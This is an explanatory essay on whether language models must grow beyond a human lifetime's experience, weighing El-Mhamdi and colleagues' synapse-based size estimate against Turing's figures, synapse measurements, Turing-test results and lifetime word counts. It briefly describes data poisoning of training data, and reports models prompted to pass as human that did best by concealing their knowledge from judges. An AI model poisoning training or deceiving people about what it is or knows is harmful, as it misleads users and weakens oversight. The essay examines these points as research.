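# Whether language models must grow beyond human lifetime experience to handle all contexts

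## The argument for much larger models, and its terms

Language models are programs that predict text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers also build them into search engines, coding tools and phone keyboards. Developers have made these models much larger over the years. How much larger they must become is partly a question about language itself, namely how much a program must hold to converse well with anybody about anything.

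In section 2.2 of *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022, revised 2023), El-Mhamdi, Hoang and colleagues argue that language models may have to be far larger than existing ones, because a model in public use has to cope with more situations than any one person meets in a lifetime. They see this as a problem. Most of the paper is about security, and they hold that larger models are harder to secure. If good language processing does need enormous models, the companies racing to build them will have trouble securing them.

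### How a language model works

Software cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decent model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris" after "the capital of France is", but spreads it over many names after "my favourite city is". To produce an answer, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

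The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the calculation. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Training sets their values, which start out more or less random. The computer runs the model on a stretch of real text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and shifts each parameter slightly to make the right tokens likelier. It then repeats the process on the next stretch. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 this way on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). In a further phase, the model improved through trial and reward in real and simulated environments.

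A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so it doesn't keep learning during use as its users do. Any knowledge it uses in a conversation must be in its parameters or in the text it is given.

The amount of information in a parameter can vary, though. Amazon's Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download, comes in versions of 2.22 terabytes, 1.17 terabytes and 626 gigabytes, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. All three have the same number of parameters, but the smaller versions store them less precisely, at roughly 8.5 and 4.5 bits each instead of 16. This matters when an argument moves from amounts of information to counts of parameters, as the 2022 argument does early on.

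### The argument step by step

Laid out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Conversation at a human level has a minimum complexity, below which no program could manage it.
2. Counts of the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, suggest that this minimum might be about 10¹³, or ten trillion.
3. A deployed model must adapt to more contexts than any one person ever meets.
4. Fully satisfactory language processing may therefore need models that are orders of magnitude larger.
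5. Larger models are more accurate.
6. Larger models are harder to secure.

The least controversial part of the argument is that a task has a minimum complexity. Mathematicians measure this by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that does the task, and Alan Turing had already guessed in 1950 how much storage a conversing machine would need. Estimating the minimum from the brain is much less reliable because a synapse is not equivalent to a parameter, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues offer the figure as a suggestion about the order of magnitude.

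Even taken at face value, the figure now supports the argument less than it might seem to. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents the first openly downloadable model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than a quarter of 10¹³. The company's previous generation, a year earlier, had one trillion, and another increase of the same proportion would give just under eight trillion. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres* reports that Alibaba, whose Qwen 3.8 Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, expects later models in the series to have between five and ten trillion. That is a plan, and according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), the company was still training its next generation in November. American developers may be closer to 10¹³ or further from it. TecnoAndroid's *Kimi K3 da 2.800 miliardi*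 notes that OpenAI and Anthropic leave parameter counts out of the public specifications of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1.

So the largest known models are about a factor of four from the supposed human level. The synapse count can't explain why models would have to grow by orders of magnitude, and the argument for that growth has to rest on the claim that a model must deal with more contexts than a person does.

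Larger models are harder to secure because training repeatedly averages adjustments based on different people's data. When the average covers trillions of numbers and those people write about very different things, a few malicious contributors can shift it a long way. They do this through data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the training data to change the model's behavior. Privacy suffers too, since a model that closely fits everyone's data can store what particular people wrote. El-Mhamdi and colleagues support the security premise with mathematical lower bounds on the error of any secure averaging method.

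They also concede that training can withstand poisoning if people's data all look alike, most contributors are honest, and each supplies enough data. The difficulty comes from differences between people. A model that has to serve everyone must learn from people in all sorts of circumstances, so the claim about contexts is the reason for wanting a larger model and also a reason to expect varied training data. By their account, nobody can properly protect training on such data.

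They recommend that regulators presume large models violate the law, for instance European data protection law, until the developers show otherwise, and they call for a moratorium on deploying and selling such models at scale. Using the paper's premises about size to argue for building a ten-trillion-parameter model would reverse its conclusion.

The argument's claims about necessary size and about security can fail independently. If a modest model can handle every context well, developers can avoid the conflict between accuracy and security, although the very large models that already exist would be no safer. Enormous models could also turn out to be necessary but harmless, in which case they would mean high electricity costs but would not justify the warning.

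### Two senses of "context"

In the technical sense, context is the text a model can use when it predicts, including the user's question, any instructions from the developer and the conversation so far. Each model has a limit on the length of this text, called its context window. Xinhua's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has a window of a million tokens, which in English is longer than *War and Peace*. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, gives the same length for both models in its V4 series.

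In the ordinary sense, a context is the situation in which people use language. "Is it ready?" means something different when asked by a cook, a client waiting for a contract, or a parent outside an operating theatre. The premise about exceeding one person's lifetime experience concerns contexts of this kind. One person speaks a few languages, works in a few trades and knows a few towns, but a popular chatbot may get questions about Turkish inheritance law and a Yoruba proverb within the same second.

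The two senses of "context" are related. A chatbot's only access to the user's kitchen or law office is through what is in its context window, so a longer window lets the user describe the situation more fully. But a model with a huge window could still fail in many contexts, because the extra length doesn't reduce the number of situations that users might describe or guarantee that the model will make sense of the description.

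The number of contexts is hard to estimate, partly because there is no agreed way to tell one from another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite Google's 2017 report that 15% of each day's search queries had never been made before. They use this figure to show that human testers could never check a model's answers in advance. It is weaker evidence of how varied contexts are, because a new query, such as one with a new misspelling of "dentist", may describe a familiar situation.

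### Three things that "scale" can mean

People who say that a larger model is better may mean one with more parameters, more training data or more computation during training. These tended to grow together in the early language models, but they don't have to, and three recent models show how widely they can diverge. The figures for Kimi K2 come from *Kimi K2*. For the V4 models, the parameter counts come from DeepSeek and the token counts from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

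| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training computation, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | about 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | about 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The gap between total parameters and parameters used per token comes from a design called a mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into many smaller networks and runs only a few of them for each token. The last column is a rough estimate from a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the parameters used per token by the number of tokens and then by six. It leaves out the later phases of training and the extra computation that long texts require.

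Whether Kimi K2 or V4-Flash is the larger model depends on the measure. Kimi K2 has three and a half times as many parameters but was trained on less than half as much text, and the computation for the two is within about 20%.

The 2022 argument is about parameters, the numbers that training has to estimate. Its security premise depends on how many there are, and its comparison with the brain is a comparison of counts. The premise about accuracy is therefore more fragile than it looks, because developers rarely change the parameter count alone. Moonshot AI put that premise plainly at the launch of Kimi K3, saying, according to Xinhua, "More parameters mean a higher ceiling for its capabilities". But the company was describing its own product, and a higher ceiling only means that a model could do more, not that it will.

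A smaller model can outperform a larger one. In 2022 DeepMind compared its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters but learned from about four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on nearly all the tests with the same computing budget, as TecnoAndroid recounts. This doesn't refute the premise that larger models are more accurate, because a larger model with the same extra data might have done better still. But it does mean that a gain in accuracy from one generation of models to the next is poor evidence that the added parameters were responsible. The industry may be drawing a similar lesson. Global Times describes competition among Chinese developers as moving from parameter counts alone towards cost and the later phases of training.

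### Two ways of going beyond a lifetime

"Beyond human lifetime experience" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model takes in more than a person does in a lifetime, or that it has more capacity than a person to store what it has learned.

DeepSeek V4-Flash shows that a model can do one without the other. Imagine someone who takes in five words every second, day and night, for eighty years. That comes to a little under 13 billion words, far more than any real person manages. V4-Flash learned from 32 trillion tokens, over a thousand times as much even if every word counts as two tokens. Its 284 billion parameters, meanwhile, are about one thirty-fifth of the 10¹³ that the synapse comparison suggests for a human being. If that comparison means anything, V4-Flash has gone far beyond a lifetime's input of language with a small fraction of a person's capacity. (Language is only part of what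 people take in, of course. Eyes and ears deliver a great deal that nobody puts into words, and a count that included it could look quite different.)

A developer could also do the reverse in principle, training a ten-trillion-parameter model on only the speech one child hears. The model would match the supposed human capacity with less than a human lifetime's input, but it would probably perform very badly.

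A model that must adapt to more contexts than one person meets has to draw on more experience than one person gets. El-Mhamdi and colleagues infer from this that the model may also need more parameters, but whether it does depends on how much the contexts have in common. A child who has learned to add can do sums that nobody has ever written down, without memorizing each one. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays, by contrast, doesn't help with the next person's, so someone who must recall them all from memory has to store every one. The argument for much larger models holds only if a good share of the world's contexts are like the birthdays, and only if the model has to store what they require in its parameters instead of looking it up.

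## How much information human-level conversation needs

Description length captures the difference between addition, which fits into a short rule, and a thousand birthdays, which don't. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use it to argue that human-level conversation has a minimum complexity, which they put at about 10¹³, drawing on Alan Turing's writing and the human brain. The measure is sound, but the estimate comes from misreading Turing and from confusing what is enough for conversation with what is necessary. At least one language model with a description length below that estimate has since performed well in Turing's test.

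### Description length

The description length of a string of symbols is the number of bits (zeros and ones) in the shortest program that prints it. A program of a few hundred bits, "write *ab* 500,000 times", can print a million-letter string that repeats "ab" throughout. If a coin toss instead decides each of the million letters, "a" for heads and "b" for tails, almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits will print the string, because the program has to contain the results of the tosses.

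A simple count shows why. There are 2ⁿ possible strings of n tosses, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than n. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that much shorter than itself. (The programming language makes little difference. Switching to another one adds at most the length of a translator between the two, which is a fixed cost.)

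The idea extends from strings to tasks, where the program only has to do the task acceptably. Many programs could converse acceptably, just as two good talkers will answer the same question differently, but only the length of the shortest one matters. How much information conversation needs therefore depends on the standard for acceptable conversation, and nobody has agreed on one.

Description length also has an awkward property, which is that no general method can compute it. Suppose somebody wrote a program that could. A second program could then use it to search through all strings in order, stop at the first one whose description length exceeds a billion bits, and print that string. But the second program is only the first one plus a few lines. If the two together come to less than a billion bits, a short program has just printed a string that no short program can print. (If they come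 to more, a larger number in the search produces the same contradiction.)

Producing a short program for a task shows that the task has a short description, but showing that no shorter program exists is much harder, and looking at the output doesn't help much. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, mentions a program he had put on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. To an outsider, the replies would have looked random. Human conversation may or may not also be simpler than it looks.

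A program's description length doesn't determine how fast it runs. A program for perfect chess needs only a page or two, since it can try every legal continuation to the end of the game and choose the best, but choosing its first move would take longer than the sun will last. A very short program for conversation might also be too slow to be useful, and a much longer one might be worth the extra length because it answers within a second.

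The existence of a short program also doesn't mean that training would find it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory*, separates claims that computers cannot produce human-level language at all, or cannot produce it in reasonable time, from claims that language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data or lack the capacity to represent it. He finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments are really about learning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a claim about capacity. They argue that if the complexity of conversation is 10¹³, no algorithm with fewer parameters will manage it. They could instead make the weaker claim that small models that converse well may exist, but only large models can learn to. That might be true, but the evidence for it would have to come from training models of different sizes, not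 from counting synapses.

Their claim also equates one bit with one parameter, although a parameter can hold several bits. If each parameter holds two to four bits of what a model has learned, a task of 10¹³ bits would need between 2.5 and 5 trillion parameters. This correction is small, but it is enough to put Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, within the range.

### What Turing estimated

According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, Turing noted that the human brain has 10¹⁵ synapses. They suppose that only 1% of these are essential for human-level conversation, which leaves 10¹³.

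The paper seems to refer to a passage by Turing about the brain's storage capacity, which doesn't mention synapses. Turing reported estimates ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, or bits. The paper uses the highest estimate and changes the unit to synapses, whereas Turing inclined to the lower values. He believed that only a very small fraction of the capacity served "the higher types of thinking" and that most of it was probably used to retain visual impressions.

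Turing also gave a figure for conversation, or at least for what he called the imitation game. In the version now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man". That is half of the 2 × 10⁹ bits he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The 2022 figure is ten thousand times larger than Turing's.

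Turing had a practical reason to care about the program's size. He said he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might produce 10⁹ digits, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a faster way, and proposed building a simple machine that could learn as a child does. El-Mhamdi and colleagues liken their own argument to this one, and the two are somewhat similar, since both start from how much has to go into the machine. But Turing's argument only required the amount to be large compared with what people could write by hand.

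None of this shows that Turing's estimate of 10⁹ bits is right. He called his beliefs conjectures and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for them. At two to four bits per parameter, 10⁹ bits is 250 to 500 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, yet its text tended to wander off the subject within a few paragraphs. Turing's guess may have been too low, or GPT-2 may have used its capacity poorly. GPT-2's failure doesn't show which, because description length depends on the best possible program of a given size, and GPT-2 was only one program.

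His standard was also modest. He forecast that in about fifty years a machine with a storage capacity of 10⁹ would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

### Enough is not the same as necessary

The inference would fail even if a better figure replaced the misquoted one. The argument for very large models needs a lower bound, a size below which conversation is impossible, but the brain's capacity gives only an upper bound on the description length of conversation. People can converse, so a human brain has enough capacity for conversation, but it may have more than conversation needs. Even the upper bound assumes that a computer could do what the brain does with the same information.

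The word "essential" appears to turn one into the other. It could mean that a particular person would lose the ability to converse without those synapses. That may well be true of some share of them, but a program built differently from a human brain might manage with far fewer. It could also mean that no system could converse with fewer. The conclusion then follows, but only because the premise already assumes it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues offer no evidence for the 1% on either reading.

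The brain may still be a rough guide to how much information conversation needs. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should have removed unused capacity, and one might guess that conversation doesn't need vastly less information than the tissue devoted to it can store. But selection could only compare brains with slightly different brains, and extra synapses may be useful because they speed up learning or make injuries less disabling, benefits that description length doesn't measure.

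El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede in a footnote that the calculation is an oversimplification, but they argue that including the brain's other sources of complexity would raise the lower bound and strengthen the case for more parameters. This would raise the estimate of what the brain can hold, but that estimate is an upper bound on the information conversation needs, so raising it makes it less informative.

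The brain's wiring is an example of such extra complexity, because neurons can store information in which connections they make as well as in how strong those connections are. *Cellular computation and cognition* gives a deliberately crude estimate of 10²⁰ bits for this wiring, which assumes that each of the cortex's 10¹⁰ neurons could connect or not connect to every other. Most of those connections are probably impossible in practice, and a much more cautious assumption of ten changeable connections per neuron gives 10¹¹ bits, a billion times fewer. Anyone who took 1% of the larger estimate as essential would have to conclude that conversation needs 10¹⁸ bits and that no existing computer model could come close to holding one.

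### How many bits a synapse holds

Neuroscientists have measured part of what is assumed in the synapse comparison. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre and contained 449 synapses.

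Bartol and colleagues relied on the occasional cases where one nerve fibre forms two synapses on the same branch of the receiving cell. Both synapses have been exposed to the same incoming signals and the same activity in the receiving cell, so if experience determines synaptic strength, they should be equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets that strength. The researchers could not measure strength directly in dead tissue, so they measured the size of the dendritic spine head, the small bulb on which the synapse sits, because it closely follows strength.

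They found 17 usable pairs, ten in this block and seven in tissue from two other rats. The members of a pair were nearly the same size, with a typical variation of about 8%, while sizes across the whole block varied by a factor of 60. With that precision, and allowing an observer to be right 69% of the time, a spine has to be about 17% larger than another before the two count as different. The number of steps of 17% that fit into a sixtyfold range is

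log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26.

Twenty-six distinguishable strengths correspond to log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Requiring the observer to be right 76% of the time instead of 69% lowers this only slightly, to 23 strengths and 4.5 bits.

Seventeen pairs from one region of the rat brain is a small sample, and Bartol and colleagues say that other regions need measuring. They regard 4.7 bits as a minimum for what one synapse can store, because errors in the reconstruction would make the pairs look less alike than they are. The real figure may be lower, though, because 26 strengths amount to 4.7 bits only if all of them are equally common, and in the rat tissue small spines greatly outnumbered large ones. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, a later analysis with a different method, gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals, and 2.7 to 2.8 for spine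 volume in the rat hippocampus. Its estimate for cortex is 1 to 1.5 × 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre, so 10¹³ bits would fit in about two teaspoons.

A synapse could hold more information than a brain can use. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting a synapse's possible states gives only an upper limit. An ideal observer could read every synapse's strength individually, but a brain has to retrieve the information through the firing of its neurons, and loses some of it. Some information is also duplicated. The pairs of synapses that made Bartol's measurement possible were nearly identical, so the second synapse in each pair added very little information.

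The number of synapses is also uncertain. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* cites an upper-bound estimate of the brain's capacity by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, who multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses by about five bits each. Their synapse count is a tenth of the one in the 2022 paper. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, had to allow for wide variation in the published numbers of neurons and synapses.

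The table shows the 2022 calculation redone with these figures, keeping the unsupported 1% and using two to four bits per parameter throughout.

| Starting point | Bits for conversation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's guess for the imitation game | 10⁹ | 0.25 to 0.5 billion |
| The 2022 figure of 10¹³, read as bits | 10¹³ | 2.5 to 5 trillion |
| 1% of 10¹⁵ synapses, at 1.9 to 4.7 bits each | 1.9 to 4.7 × 10¹³ | 5 to 24 trillion |
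| 1% of 10¹⁴ synapses, at 1.9 to 4.7 bits each | 1.9 to 4.7 × 10¹² | 0.5 to 2.4 trillion |

The third row's range includes ten trillion, so treating a synapse as roughly one parameter is less careless than it sounds. But using the lower synapse count alone brings the requirement down to a size that several open models have already reached, and Turing's guess is at least a thousand times lower still. The estimates vary too much for the table to support any particular minimum.

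### A smaller model in Turing's game

The size of a program that converses at a human level is an upper bound on the information such conversation needs, however much the brain contains, so it is better evidence than any of these calculations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested four programs in the three-party version of the game. Two were the language models GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta. The other two, included for comparison, were OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

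Each interrogator spent five minutes chatting with another participant and a program on a split screen, then chose which one was human. The participants were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game. Interrogators who could not tell the difference would pick the program half the time.

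Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Llama in 56% when both models were told to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the models were told only to convince the interrogator that they were human, the rates fell to 36% and 38%. Interrogators picked GPT-4o, which was tested only with the shorter instruction, in 21% of its games, and ELIZA in 23%.

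Only Llama can be compared with the 10¹³ figure, because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models. Llama has 405 billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth of 10¹³. It is also below the figure if 10¹³ is read as bits, since at a full 16 bits per parameter the model takes up 6.5 × 10¹² bits, and the instructions about slang add almost nothing. If passing for human for five minutes counts as human-level conversation, the description length of human-level conversation is below 10¹³, whatever one assumes about synapses. It may be far below, because Jones and Bergen chose these two models for doing best in a preliminary trial of seven, not for being the smallest that could pass.

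The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer round in which 205 new Prolific participants had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. The median conversation now had 22 messages. Judges picked Llama as the human in 84 of 151 games, again 56%. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, was picked 59% of the time, and ELIZA 17%.

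The two figures of 56% are not quite comparable, because the five-minute figure combines two groups that behaved differently. Llama scored 65% among Prolific participants and 45% among students. All the fifteen-minute judges came from Prolific, so the like-for-like change is a fall from 65% to 56%. With around 150 games on each side, that gap could easily be luck. But Llama also did somewhat worse in longer games within the original study, so judges might still be able to identify it given an hour or an afternoon. Jones and Bergen list conversations of that length as still to be tested, along with expert judges, judges paid for being right, and judges who can practise.

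Shared context may partly explain the difference between the two groups of judges. Jones and Bergen suggest that one reason students judged better is that they were talking to fellow students and could ask about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang. The students also asked more logic and mathematics questions, so local knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

Among Prolific participants in the five-minute games, ELIZA fooled judges 27% of the time, close to the 30% in Turing's forecast, even though it is millions of times smaller than Llama. Some of those judges thought it was human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The description length of "conversation" could therefore differ by many orders of magnitude between a pass mark of 30% and one of 50%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do specify "quality" conversation, so they could fairly object that they did not mean five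 minutes of chat. Guerzhoy describes a much stricter test, which would require a program to be indistinguishable from people in any context, even to experts checking its knowledge and reasoning.

Jones and Bergen's judges did little checking of that kind. Small talk came up in 61% of the five-minute games, and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When judges did consider knowledge, ignorance was a fairly reliable sign of a human, so a model did best by hiding much of what it knew. A chatbot that has to help with Turkish inheritance law needs to know the subject, even if most people don't. The game shows that a model can sound like one person with far less than 10¹³, but it barely tests whether the model knows what that person has learned over the years, let alone what everyone else has.

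## What a person takes in and retains over a lifetime

Researchers can count the words a person hears and reads and test what they remember, so what a person learns over a lifetime is easier to measure than what conversation requires. Language models are trained on thousands of times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Yet the information people have been shown to retain would fit in a fairly small model, and it is harder to explain how they learn it from so few words.

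### Words heard and read

*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that American children have encountered fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore, 2022) gives a range of ten to fifty million words for a five-year-old.

*How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates adults' exposure to conversation from recordings of students who wore microphones and spoke about 16,000 words a day. If the students heard as many words as they spoke, their conversations would total 11.7 million words a year, or slightly more than 700 million by the age of 60. Half of these are the speaker's own words, which hardly count as input. Counting only the words heard, the same rate gives 70 million by the age of twelve, in line with the figure for American children.

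Brysbaert and colleagues also calculate some extreme cases. Someone who watched the channel BBC1 constantly would hear 1.64 billion words by age 60. Someone who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours every day from birth would have read 6.3 billion by the same age.

A bookish but possible life falls in between, at about two billion words. Eighty years of conversation at their rate comes to 0.9 billion, three hours of television a day adds 0.3 billion, and two hours of reading a day from age ten, at 250 words a minute, adds 0.8 billion.

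| Person | Words met | DeepSeek V4-Flash's training text, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Child at the start of adolescence | 100 million | 240,000 |
| Sixty-year-old, conversation only | 700 million | 34,000 |
| Bookish eighty-year-old | 2 billion | 12,000 |
| Sixty-year-old who has never stopped reading | 6.3 billion | 3,800 |

The last column assumes three English words for every four tokens, a common rule of thumb, which turns V4-Flash's 32 trillion tokens into 24 trillion words. No single person could have used all of that text. The training text for Meta's Llama 3, for example, covered dozens of languages and was 17% computer code. But even a tenth of V4-Flash's text would be 1,200 times the bookish eighty-year-old's total.

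### What the senses add

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has objected that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. He estimates that a four-year-old has received more data through the eyes than a large language model reads in training.

Whether that is true of a current model depends on the assumed rate of sensory input. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) puts the input from all the senses at about 10⁷ bits a second, or 5.8 × 10¹⁴ bits over that time. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives 2.8 × 10⁸ bits a second for vision alone, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bits in total. V4-Flash's training text comes to about 10¹⁵ bits, at four bytes per token. So the child has received either a little over half as much data as the model or sixteen times as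 much, and the enormous gap in the table disappears on both estimates.

The essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, finds this unconvincing because raw sensory data is extremely redundant. Someone sitting in front of a screen receives millions of bits every second, nearly all of them the same as the second before. He writes that attempts to measure what an image contains usually arrive at the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

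His figure allows a fairer comparison. People move their eyes about three times a second. If every glance supplied 1,000 tokens, a four-year-old would have taken in about 170 billion, less than 1% of what V4-Flash was trained on. By age eighty, the total would be five trillion, or about a sixth of V4-Flash's training data. This estimate assumes that every glance brings something new, even when a person is looking at a familiar room.

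Gwern also points out that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, which would be impossible if sensory bandwidth mattered so much. He concedes that they do much worse on language tasks, which are the relevant ones here. But a deaf child whom nobody teaches to sign misses the words as well as the sounds, so their worse results don't show that language depends on a lot of sensory data.

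The senses may matter more for clarifying what words mean than for how many bits per second they deliver. Moore cites evidence that young children at first learn an object's name only when the object is in the centre of their view. A toddler who hears "cup" while looking at a cup has far fewer possible meanings to choose from than a program that has only the surrounding words.

### What people keep

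In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people remember from how well they do on memory tests. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe one of his methods. Suppose that the brain stores each picture it sees as a random string of bits. If the strings are short, a new picture will often match a stored one by accident, and the person will claim to recognize something they have never seen. The number of mistakes therefore reveals how long the strings must be. Landauer's answer was 10 to 14 bits per item. For words, he used a dictionary to estimate how many Stanford students knew, and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each. All his methods pointed to a total of around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. (Turing had guessed the same number for a program that could play the imitation game.)

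Mollica and Piantadosi estimate only how much people know about their language. They count the bits a learner would need to get from all the reasonable possibilities to the right ones.

- The sounds take 750 bits, for 50 distinct speech sounds at 15 bits each.
- The forms of 40,000 words and idioms take 400,000 bits. Ten bits per word are enough because most of a word's sounds are predictable from the others.
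- The meanings take 12 million bits. Each word occupies a small region in a space of 300 dimensions, and finding the region takes about one bit per dimension.
- Word frequencies take 80,000 bits. When 251 people had to say which of two words was commoner, they were right 76.6% of the time, about as often as if they sorted words into four classes, which takes two bits per word.
- The grammar takes 697 bits.

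The total is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with Mollica and Piantadosi's lower and upper estimates at 0.8 million and 41 million bits. Meanings make up 96% of the total, and that part depends heavily on the assumed number of dimensions. The number of words is more certain. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that the average 20-year-old American knows 42,000, not counting names and inflected forms. But in both studies, a word can count as known when a person has only a rough idea of its meaning, such as that an accordion is a musical instrument, without knowing how it is played.

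Zheng and Meister instead measured how fast people can make choices that affect the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains their approach with typing. Which key the typist presses counts as information, but how hard they press it doesn't, because the text comes out the same. English carries 1 to 1.5 bits per letter, according to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*, since the next letter is often easy to guess. A typist working at 120 words a minute makes about ten keystrokes a second, and so produces 10 to 15 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found rates of around 10 bits a second across very different activities, including tests of perception and memory.

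The table puts these figures on a common scale, assuming 80 years with 16 waking hours a day.

| What is counted | Bits per waking second | Bits in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the senses deliver | 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Choices that affect a task (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| What memory tests reveal (Landauer) | 0.6 | 10⁹ |
| Knowledge of one's language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 0.007 | 1.2 × 10⁷ |

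These estimates are compatible because people ignore nearly everything that reaches their senses, forget most of what they attend to, and remember only a small part that is about language. The synapse counts are used to estimate how much a brain can store, whereas Landauer estimated how much people could show they had retained.

At two to four bits per parameter, the 10⁹ bits Landauer estimated for one person's memories would fit in 250 to 500 million parameters. V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, could hold about 570 to 1,100 such lifetimes of memories. His figure is probably too low for this purpose, since tests with pictures and words don't measure skills such as riding a bicycle or calming a frightened horse. Other researchers have also criticized his methods in detail. Still, one person's memories alone would require 10¹³ parameters only if his figure were at least 20,000 times too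 low.

### What evolution may supply

A model starts training with more or less random parameters, whereas a newborn's brain is the product of a long evolutionary history. If people inherit much of what they need for language, comparing a model's training with a single human lifetime is biased against the model.

Linguists have argued for decades about how much of their knowledge of language people inherit. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a child could learn to move the first "is" to the front, which would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Or the child could learn to move the "is" of the main clause, which would produce the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Both rules work for simpler sentences, such as "The dog is hungry". Noam Chomsky and others hold that children hear too few sentences that show which rule is right to choose by evidence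 alone, so something inborn must exclude the wrong rules. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

The genome limits how much can be inborn. It has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. People may inherit useful habits of learning, but hardly an encyclopedia's worth of facts, and certainly not the law of a country founded last century. Those habits may take up very little space. If Mollica and Piantadosi are roughly right that grammar takes up 697 bits, about as much as 87 characters of plain text, then inheriting all of it would save almost no storage, but it could still spare a child from having to hear billions of words.

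Gwern doubts that evolution gave people an especially efficient kind of brain. Human brains look to him like scaled-up primate brains, and the learning rules neuroscientists have proposed do no better than the standard method for training artificial networks. He suggests that people may learn from so little data because their brains are so large. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections and sees comparatively little data, while developers train much smaller networks on far more. Perhaps a very large network, trained in the right way, finds general rules sooner and memorizes less.

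This would be a new argument for large models. The extra parameters would help the model learn and would not need to store facts. But Gwern himself labels the proposal unlikely, and testing it properly would require training models with trillions of parameters on unusually little text.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train models on 100 million words or fewer, with a separate track for 10 million. Much of the scoring uses BLiMP, a test of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". A model gets a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Individual people agree with the answer key a little under 90% of the time, and a group's combined judgement agrees 96% of the time.

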